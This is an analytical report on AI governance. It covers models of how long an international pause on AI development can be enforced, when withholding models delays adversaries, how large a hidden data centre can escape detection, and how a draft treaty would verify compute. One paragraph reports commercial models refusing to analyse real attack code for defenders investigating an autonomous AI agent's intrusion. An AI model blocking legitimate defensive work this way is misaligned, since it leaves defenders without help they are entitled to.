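Monitoring changes the calculation by making a breakout risky. Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. They discover it within a response window of w months with probability 1 − exp(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the value of a race. If they don't, the cheater gets the value of a successful breakout. A country prefers to comply when

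exp(−mw) × T + (1 − exp(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

In the baseline, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The number rises with the temptation to cheat.

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at a cost of η per unit of intensity. It will join only if cooperation minus this cost is worth at least as much as a race, which sets the most monitoring it will accept:

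m ≤ (C − R)/η.

With η = 27, the limit is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. An agreement can satisfy both conditions only while the window is at least ηξ/(C − R), or 6.89 months. The follower's window starts at 12 months and shrinks to this length by month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
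|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

In this model, a 32% chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating on the first day. A government that cheated anyway would therefore succeed 68% of the time. Even under the most intensive monitoring that the countries would accept, cheating on the first day would have a 51% chance of success. The agreement protects a country from a rival that weighs the risks as Gan assumes, but much less from one that is overconfident or does not believe in the danger.

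The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is believable in the baseline because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. But the baseline risks are lower than those in Gan's own simulations, where a race has an 80% probability of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, so monitoring cannot deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

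Lower danger doesn't necessarily make an agreement last longer. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, each country's threat to race if the other cheats is believable immediately, but the countries gain less from cooperating. At the baseline monitoring cost, their agreement holds only until month 0.1. In this model, an agreement can hold only if the danger is large enough to be worth avoiding but small enough that each side would still race if the other cheated.

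### What moves the date

Growth in compute shrinks the window, but the month in which cooperation fails depends mostly on chosen inputs, which Gan varied one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
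| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |

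Monitoring cost has one of the largest effects in Gan's model, but nobody has measured it in the model's units. The parameter η expresses this cost relative to the value a government places on survival and strategic control, and there is no evidence for that value either. The 18.9-month estimate is therefore no more reliable than the guess that η is 27. If η is half that, cooperation holds through month 31.8, and a breakout started later could not succeed before a 36-month pause ended.

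Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan supposes that the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by 32%. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and the countries will pay for more monitoring, so the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. The benefit remains as long as verifying the safety programme adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

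A pause is harder to sustain between near-equal rivals. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, because the critical window would be 3.45 months. But according to Gan's formula, the follower's window would shrink from 4.4 months to that length after only about five months.

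If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. At the baseline cost, the countries cannot sustain an agreement if six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but they can sustain one until month 22.8 if it takes 18 months. The size of a decisive lead is probably the most important unknown for a pause between close rivals, because it depends on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

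The same question matters even when one country is clearly behind. Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But in the baseline simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months still fails to reach the final stage first. After overtaking, it has nobody to copy from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. If what matters is finishing first, this follower's breakout would not be decisive. The time it takes to overtake the leader, which Gan measures, matters when the follower's lead is itself dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce the leader.

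Other simplifications may make the model too optimistic. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that each government learns of their discoveries immediately. Even when an agreement is possible, a race remains possible, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will also cheat. But Gan also leaves out repeated negotiations, which might make cooperation easier by giving each country a future relationship to protect.

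In Gan's model, the speed of AI progress has little effect on how long cooperation lasts. Doubling the full-speed path from 18 months to 36 moved the last month of cooperation only from 18.9 to 19.1, but it raised the probability of catastrophe after a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3% to 10.3%.

### What would stop the clock

Gan's result holds only if the follower's research capacity keeps growing during the pause. If the countries agreed to stop adding compute, the response window would stop shrinking. A compute cap from the first day would hold the window at 12 months. A cap after one year would hold it at 8.61 months, still above the critical length of 6.89 months. A cap could not sustain an agreement whose window was too short from the start.

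Slower compute growth would also prolong cooperation. For two equal countries with a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula puts the end of cooperation at month 12.4 if compute doubles every six months. If it doubles every nine months, close to the recent rate for the world's quarterly chip sales, cooperation ends at month 17.1. As growth approaches zero, the end date moves back without limit. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes its growth rate as "a fast case rather than an estimate", since it matches the spending of one of the fastest-growing AI companies.

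A cap on chips would not be enough if methods kept improving. In Gan's model, countries that comply stop all capability research, but the AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, their staff would continue to make models cheaper to run. These improvements would shorten the response window, just as more chips would. *AI 2040*, the group's plan for an international slowdown, includes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could use its accumulated chips to race ahead if the agreement collapsed.

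Governments could also set an end date before the window becomes too short. Once the time left in a pause is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, the leader will restart before a new secret programme can overtake it. In the baseline, cooperation holds until month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. A pause of just under 26 months would therefore end before a secret programme begun after month 18.9 could succeed, although inspections would have to intensify until then. Gan does not solve this case, and the simple payoffs omit what a cheater might gain by narrowing the gap just before the restart.

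Inspections of declared data centres could lengthen the window too. In Gan's model, the follower can use its entire research programme for a secret advance, but a real cheater might have to rely on a small hidden stock of chips. If it could use only a tenth of its compute and diffusion continued as before, its catch-up time under the constant-speed formula would rise from 12 months to nearly 20, or to nearly 28 with a hundredth of its compute. The extra time would matter to inspectors because methods such as the one in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) aim to find hidden computing within two years.

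Some of the best ways to extend a pause are nonproliferation measures. According to Gan, halving the rate of diffusion, for example by protecting algorithms, would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, which chip controls could do, would lengthen it to 13.5. Governments that plan to pause therefore have a reason to start with export controls and better security, although a follower may be less willing to sign an agreement with a country that restricts its access to chips.

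### Whom a restriction delays

Commey models an AI that could help both attackers and defenders. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states, want it, and so does a wide range of defenders, including hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. If the developer withholds the AI, both groups look for a substitute. They might develop one, download a foreign open-weight model or, in the adversaries' case, steal one.

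Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ a year. The probability that it has one after t years is 1 − exp(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are 12.6 and 17.1 months. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute.

Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries an advantage in access of

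exp(−λ_D t) − exp(−λ_S t)

at time t, where λ_S is the adversaries' rate and λ_D is the defenders'. This is positive at every date if λ_S is greater than λ_D, and negative at every date if it is smaller. Adding up the difference over time, with less weight on later years, doesn't change the sign. Restriction thus favours adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Defenders may be slower because they have to use models legally, with limited staff and money. They may also run into safeguards meant for attackers. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Commercial models refused to analyse requests that contained real attack code, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This one incident shows that safeguards can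 obstruct defenders, but not how often or for how long.

Publication can still be the worse policy when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. A published model also reaches people who would misuse it only if it were easy to obtain, and its developer cannot recall the weights. If the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence, publication could help adversaries more even if they were already finding substitutes quickly. Defenders may also be the faster group. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year, because most defenders would have had a substitute anyway.

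Whether nonproliferation delays anyone thus depends on whom it is meant to stop. A state that already has an equivalent model loses nothing when a developer withholds another, but a small terrorist group with no chips and few skilled members may go a long time without a substitute. Commey's argument is a stronger objection to withholding models from major powers than to a programme like that of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which aims to keep them from terrorists and small states.

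### How long a defender-first window remains useful

A developer can also give selected defenders access for a fixed period before it publishes a model's weights. This defender-first window is useful if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before publication. A software fix, for example, protects nobody until organisations have tested and installed it.

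Let the selected defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year, let the adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and let the window last τ years. The probability density for deployment at time t is μ exp(−μt), and the probability that adversaries still lack a substitute is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the length of the window gives the probability of success:

P = ∫₀^τ μ exp(−μt) exp(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

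The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the probability that defenders would win if the window never closed. The second part of the formula accounts for the deadline.

Commey gives an example in which a year's head start helps very little. Defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5), and adversaries find a substitute in three months on average (λ = 4). With a one-year window, the probability of success is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − exp(−4.5)), or 11.0%. An unlimited window would raise it only to 11.1%. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to about 20% within the original year.

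The table applies the formula to this example and to Commey's baseline, in which defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy. The middle row keeps the baseline deployment speed but shortens adversaries' wait to 5.5 months. This is the midpoint of a four-to-seven-month range that Commey cites from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released that much earlier.

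| Average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 37% | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Most of the benefit comes early in all three cases. The middle row is only a rough guide because it is based on the lag between model releases, not the time a particular adversary needs to obtain and use a model. Commey also assumes that a group is as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in any later month. If adversaries instead always had to wait exactly 5.5 months, defenders deploying at the same speed would succeed 68% of the time in a 12-month window, rather than 53%.

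Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. At the baseline, the best choice is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which is longer than the formula alone would justify because waiting also postpones the lasting harm that publication might do. But Commey considered only windows of up to two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation.

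The ranking changes with the inputs. Across 2,048 input combinations, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages partly reflect the input ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

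Nobody has good estimates of the most important inputs: how quickly sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Commey also treats the groups' searches as independent, which excludes a leak that supplies everyone at once and could suddenly end a defender-first window.

Commey recommends tying early access to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date. For Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, this would mean counting the vulnerabilities the partners had fixed by the time similar capabilities appeared elsewhere.

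### Why the limits differ

Gan's 18.9 months and Commey's 1.72 years measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two restraints last about equally long. Gan's figure is the point at which two governments would no longer pay to enforce a pause. Commey's is the delay before publication that gives the greatest net benefit. Commey's model has no inspectors and assumes the developer can easily keep its own AI model secure. The restriction loses its value because adversaries obtain the capability elsewhere.

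The two restraints therefore depend on different conditions. A pause lasts longer if monitoring becomes cheaper, the leader can restart faster or compute stops growing. A defender-first window becomes more useful if adversaries find substitutes more slowly or defenders deploy protection faster. Lengthening the window helps only while there is still a good chance that adversaries have not caught up.

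Cheaper computing would probably weaken both restraints. Gan includes this effect, but Commey keeps the rate at which adversaries find a substitute constant. If that rate started at the baseline of 0.95 and tripled over a year, adversaries would have an 18% chance of still lacking a substitute after 12 months, instead of 39%. Limits on chip production could therefore preserve a pause and give defenders more time.

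The models support only part of the claim that nonproliferation is open-ended while a pause can be temporary. In Commey's model, withholding a capability from sophisticated adversaries stops being useful once they have a substitute, but controlled access can remain useful indefinitely against people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. A pause can be temporary in Gan's model, but the month in which it becomes too expensive to enforce does not depend on whether researchers have learned to build the next system safely. If they need five years and the agreement can hold for two, governments will have to cap compute or find cheaper ways to monitor one another to make the pause last long enough.

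## At what size hidden computing can no longer be detected

A compute cap restrains only the chips that inspectors know about, so its value depends on how small a data centre they can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put that limit at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts of power, for a site whose owner does not try to hide it. They call such a limit an enforcement breaking point.

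### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be controlled. Enforcers must therefore stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find the chips that are already elsewhere.

Monitored sites remain controllable even if fewer chips are enough to break the rules, though enforcement becomes more expensive as the rules cover more sites. Inspectors check each chip, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the whole building.

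New chips are also fairly easy to track for now, because so few companies make them. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Governments could monitor these suppliers and, in the worst case, halt production. If a violation someday required much less computing, simpler chips from a secret plant might be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect even such a plant to be larger and easier to find than a data centre big enough for the violation.

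The search for hidden data centres is therefore the most likely to fail first. A smaller site gives weaker signs of its purpose and looks like a greater number of ordinary buildings. If governments controlled all new chips, they would have to search only for chips that companies had sold before the agreement began. But two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no measure for finding hidden sites, so they would monitor only the chips that members chose to declare.

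### What a site looks like from outside

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best visible clue. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large water-cooled chillers or tall arrays of cooling towers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A large array beside a small building is therefore suspicious, but it isn't proof. Out of every million smaller buildings, 30,000 have a cooling tower, and analysts would have to distinguish the tall arrays from the smaller units on other buildings' roofs.

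A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on a roof or a concrete pad. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its consumption stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts of data centres from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their own figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low.

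| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Other users with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States |

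The main test of satellite detection used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites Clymer tested in total, so the result above 10 MW could be based on many sites or only a few.

Four misses are also too few to show where detection fails. A classifier that recognises half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Clymer's classifier missed sites of up to 3.2 MW but was not tested on any between 3.2 MW and 10 MW. The true limit for this method could therefore be closer to 3,000 H100-equivalents than to 10,000.

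A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms, though the paper doesn't estimate how many. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, inspectors searching a million buildings would have to rule out a thousand innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter, to be followed by other evidence.

Collecting much of the evidence of hidden computing requires cooperation. Any country with satellites can photograph a rival's territory, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and power monitoring requires records from its utilities. Instruments that measure vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can confirm a suspicion, but only if someone places them near the site. A training cluster's most distinctive network traffic stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications reveals little.

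*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could lead inspectors to an undeclared one even if it looks ordinary. Whistleblowers could also expose it. Small sites are harder to find in these ways too, because they buy less and employ fewer people who might talk.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining detection methods that fail for different reasons. If satellites would find 70% of hidden sites and power records would independently find 50%, the two together would find 85%. The gain is probably smaller for small sites, because their size makes both methods more likely to miss them.

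### How many chips are unaccounted for

Inspectors can also use sales figures to look for chips that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates for this. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. These totals appear to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world's stock.

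Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster that large would be a hundred times the size at which detection starts to fail.

The bound is less secure than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales and divides them among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, rather than tracing individual chips. The result shows who owns the chips but not where they are. The estimate for Google's own TPU chips, for example, ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A company or government could move 10,000 chips out of a stock of that size without visibly changing the estimate.

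Smuggling creates a similar gap. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* tallies allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Official investigators would have better information than Epoch AI, because they could demand sales records from Nvidia and TSMC and then send auditors to count the chips.

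Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates that figure to November 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts from news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then draws on permits and company disclosures. Coverage nearly tripled in ten months as Epoch AI expanded this work, which suggests that the earlier figure was low more because the search had been limited than because the buildings were hard to find.

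The public catalogue is much weaker on China, where an American inspector would most want to look. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Large Chinese sites can still be detected, though. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has roughly 100,000, ten times the proposed breaking point.

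*Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown with joint American and Chinese control of chips, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to others. The missing 1.5% would still amount to about 300,000 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirty sites at the proposed breaking point.

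A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the group's more detailed analysis that China, with a year to prepare, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be 1.4% or less of the world's stock only if that stock exceeded 100 million, about five times the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. An agreement that starts later could therefore leave a larger secret reserve even if inspectors find the same share of chips. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

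### How firm the 10,000-chip limit is

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study, Clymer's. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that no public study describes. For both reasons, the real limit could be lower.

Deliberate concealment raises the size at which computing can go undetected, but nobody has measured by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that satellite images and similar methods would struggle to detect hidden sites with strong operational security. Concealment matters more for a pause between major powers than for keeping AI from criminals, because a state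 has the money and authority to hide a large site.

Newer chips also allow more computing to be hidden, because satellites and utilities detect heat and power use, not computing. Koopmanschap and Barten convert 10 MW into 10,000 H100-equivalents using the power consumption of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt was improving by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, it would improve by a factor of 3.2 in four years, so a 10 MW site full of current chips might hold about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

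A violator might also divide the work among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better methods of distributed training could let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. Ten such sites would be as powerful as one site of 50,000 chips, apart from losses in communication, but each would have the outward signs of a much smaller site. Companies normally prefer one big site because it is simpler and faster, but a ban on large runs would give a violator a reason to accept the inconvenience of several. This is one reason the paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings.

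### The hardware for training and for running a model

How much hardware a violator needs depends on whether they want to train a new model or run an existing one. A violator with fewer chips can train the same model by running them for longer. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nine and a half months.

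Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips would hold one copy of a one-terabyte open-weight model. Chips usually come in servers of eight, and the model also needs some working memory, so 16 chips is a reasonable minimum. The table applies both calculations to sites of different sizes.

| H100 chips | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP | Copies of a one-terabyte model |
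|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 6,250 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 625 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 62 |
| 100 | 79 years | 6 |
| 16 | 495 years | 1 |

A hidden site near the size at which detection fails could therefore already complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same site about four years. A site with 1,000 chips is too slow today for either run. But if the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, then four years from now a site of that size could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP run in about five weeks.

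Running a single copy of a large model takes only about 16 kilowatts. The smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider uses six times as much power and already has no distinctive outward sign. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of chips this small, but inspectors would have to learn about them from sales records or informants.

### How the limit affects each regime

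A pause on the largest training runs would apply to computing well above the size at which detection fails. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, which is 100 to 250 times the limit, although DeepMind divided that capacity among many projects. Sites for the largest runs also draw conspicuous amounts of power. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading one in 2030 would need 9,000 MW if growth continued, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

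*Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the number needed starts at 100,000 and falls by a factor of three each year, it stays above that limit for 2.1 years. Raising the limit to 32,000 to allow for more efficient chips shortens this to about one year. Tracking new chips would at least stop the limit from rising further, because a hidden site would have to use old ones.

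Detection becomes unreliable sooner under nonproliferation than under a pause when nonproliferation aims to deny a fixed capability to small groups. The required compute falls at the same rate under either policy, but a nonproliferation regime often covers capabilities that the leading developers passed some time ago. If a capability took 100,000 chips to train three years ago and the requirement has fallen threefold each year, it now takes about 3,700, few enough that a search for data centres would be unreliable from the day the regime began.

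Even then, few terrorist groups could buy the thousands of AI chips needed to train such a model or recruit people who know how to use them, so the need for money and skill would still protect the public for some time after detection had failed. A government also has more power over its own residents than over a rival state, because it can demand their utility records and search their buildings. But the police have to name a building to get a warrant, and they could not use electricity records to identify one that drew 100 kilowatts.

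Detection depends more on the size of the computing site than on whether the policy is called a pause or nonproliferation. Export controls aimed at a rival state's largest clusters and a pause on large training runs both target computing large enough to detect. But if a pause also forbids using existing models for AI research, inspectors would have to find sites that only run models, and these may be too small to detect. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could run 625 copies of a one-terabyte model, each working on many tasks at once.

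Once outsiders have a copy of a dangerous model, searching for hardware offers almost no protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring deployed models as difficult because inspectors would need to know about every copy. It identifies a promising approach, which is to keep the weights inside a well-guarded data centre and monitor that data centre closely. Nonproliferation against small groups therefore has to rely mainly on the developer's security, while satellites and power records can help enforce a pause.

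The two regimes also differ in how many missed sites they can tolerate. One undetected group with a stolen model may be enough to defeat a regime meant to keep terrorists from engineering a virus. An agreement between major powers can survive some hidden chips if they are too few to change the balance between them. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a secret project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also warns that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other would become impossible once academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers.

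That decade depends on what the complying countries do in the meantime. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, they keep adding chips and raise the permitted level of capability together, so the secret project has to catch up with rivals that are still advancing. In a strict freeze, those rivals would stop advancing, so the same hidden chips would be a greater danger and inspectors would have less room for error.

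## Checking declared chips, training runs and research

Governments can locate the large data centres that hold most AI chips, but outsiders cannot see what those chips are computing, because the same hardware can serve customers one week and train a new model the next.

To rule out a large violation, inspectors would have to confirm four things, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

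- Each declared job ran as its owner described it.
- The declared jobs complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other substantial work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

A cheater who understands the system will exploit the weakest check, so strong evidence on three of these points provides little assurance if evidence on the fourth is weak. The search for hidden facilities addresses the last point, while checking the other three requires access to known sites.

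### What the draft agreement would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full treaty text. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and initially be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and share everything it learned with both countries, which would also run their own checks.

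The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise keep improving them. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.

These numbers fit together. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak rate performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The owner of the largest permitted unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments freely but would need two years to complete a forbidden run. (This rate is about 2.5 times the one behind the earlier estimates for hidden sites, which assumed more precise arithmetic.)

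The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs now exceed 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms will make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable each year.

The agreement would last indefinitely, and its members would review it every three years. They might lift the restrictions once researchers had shown for years that they could make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, and once strong controls on misuse and proliferation were in place. This might take decades, and governments would still have to enforce those controls after lifting the restrictions. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.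 Other members could still use force against it if it then pursued superintelligence.

### From registration to an approved training run

Verification would begin with each country registering, within 120 days, the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit. It would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into shared, monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips later would require 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

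The proposal's own timetable casts doubt on the 120-day deadline. Inspectors would begin monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But they would have two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the chips at declared sites, while instruments measured power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also restrict the hardware. Slow cables between chips would allow a data centre to serve customers but not to train large models, because training a model across many chips requires much faster connections than running a finished one. This works for the training methods of 2025, but new ways of training across slow connections could defeat it, which is one reason the draft bans research on them.

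A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

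If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This would be expensive, but confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work. A pause could therefore begin before the more sophisticated checks were ready, if governments were willing to lose the use of some data centres.

The weakest part of the draft may be its procedure for inspecting suspicious sites. A country could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours of approval, but the Executive Council must approve each request by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services for proof.

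### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence about how a country uses its chips. They call these sources layers because each could in principle cover all four points, so if one failed, the others would remain.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable |
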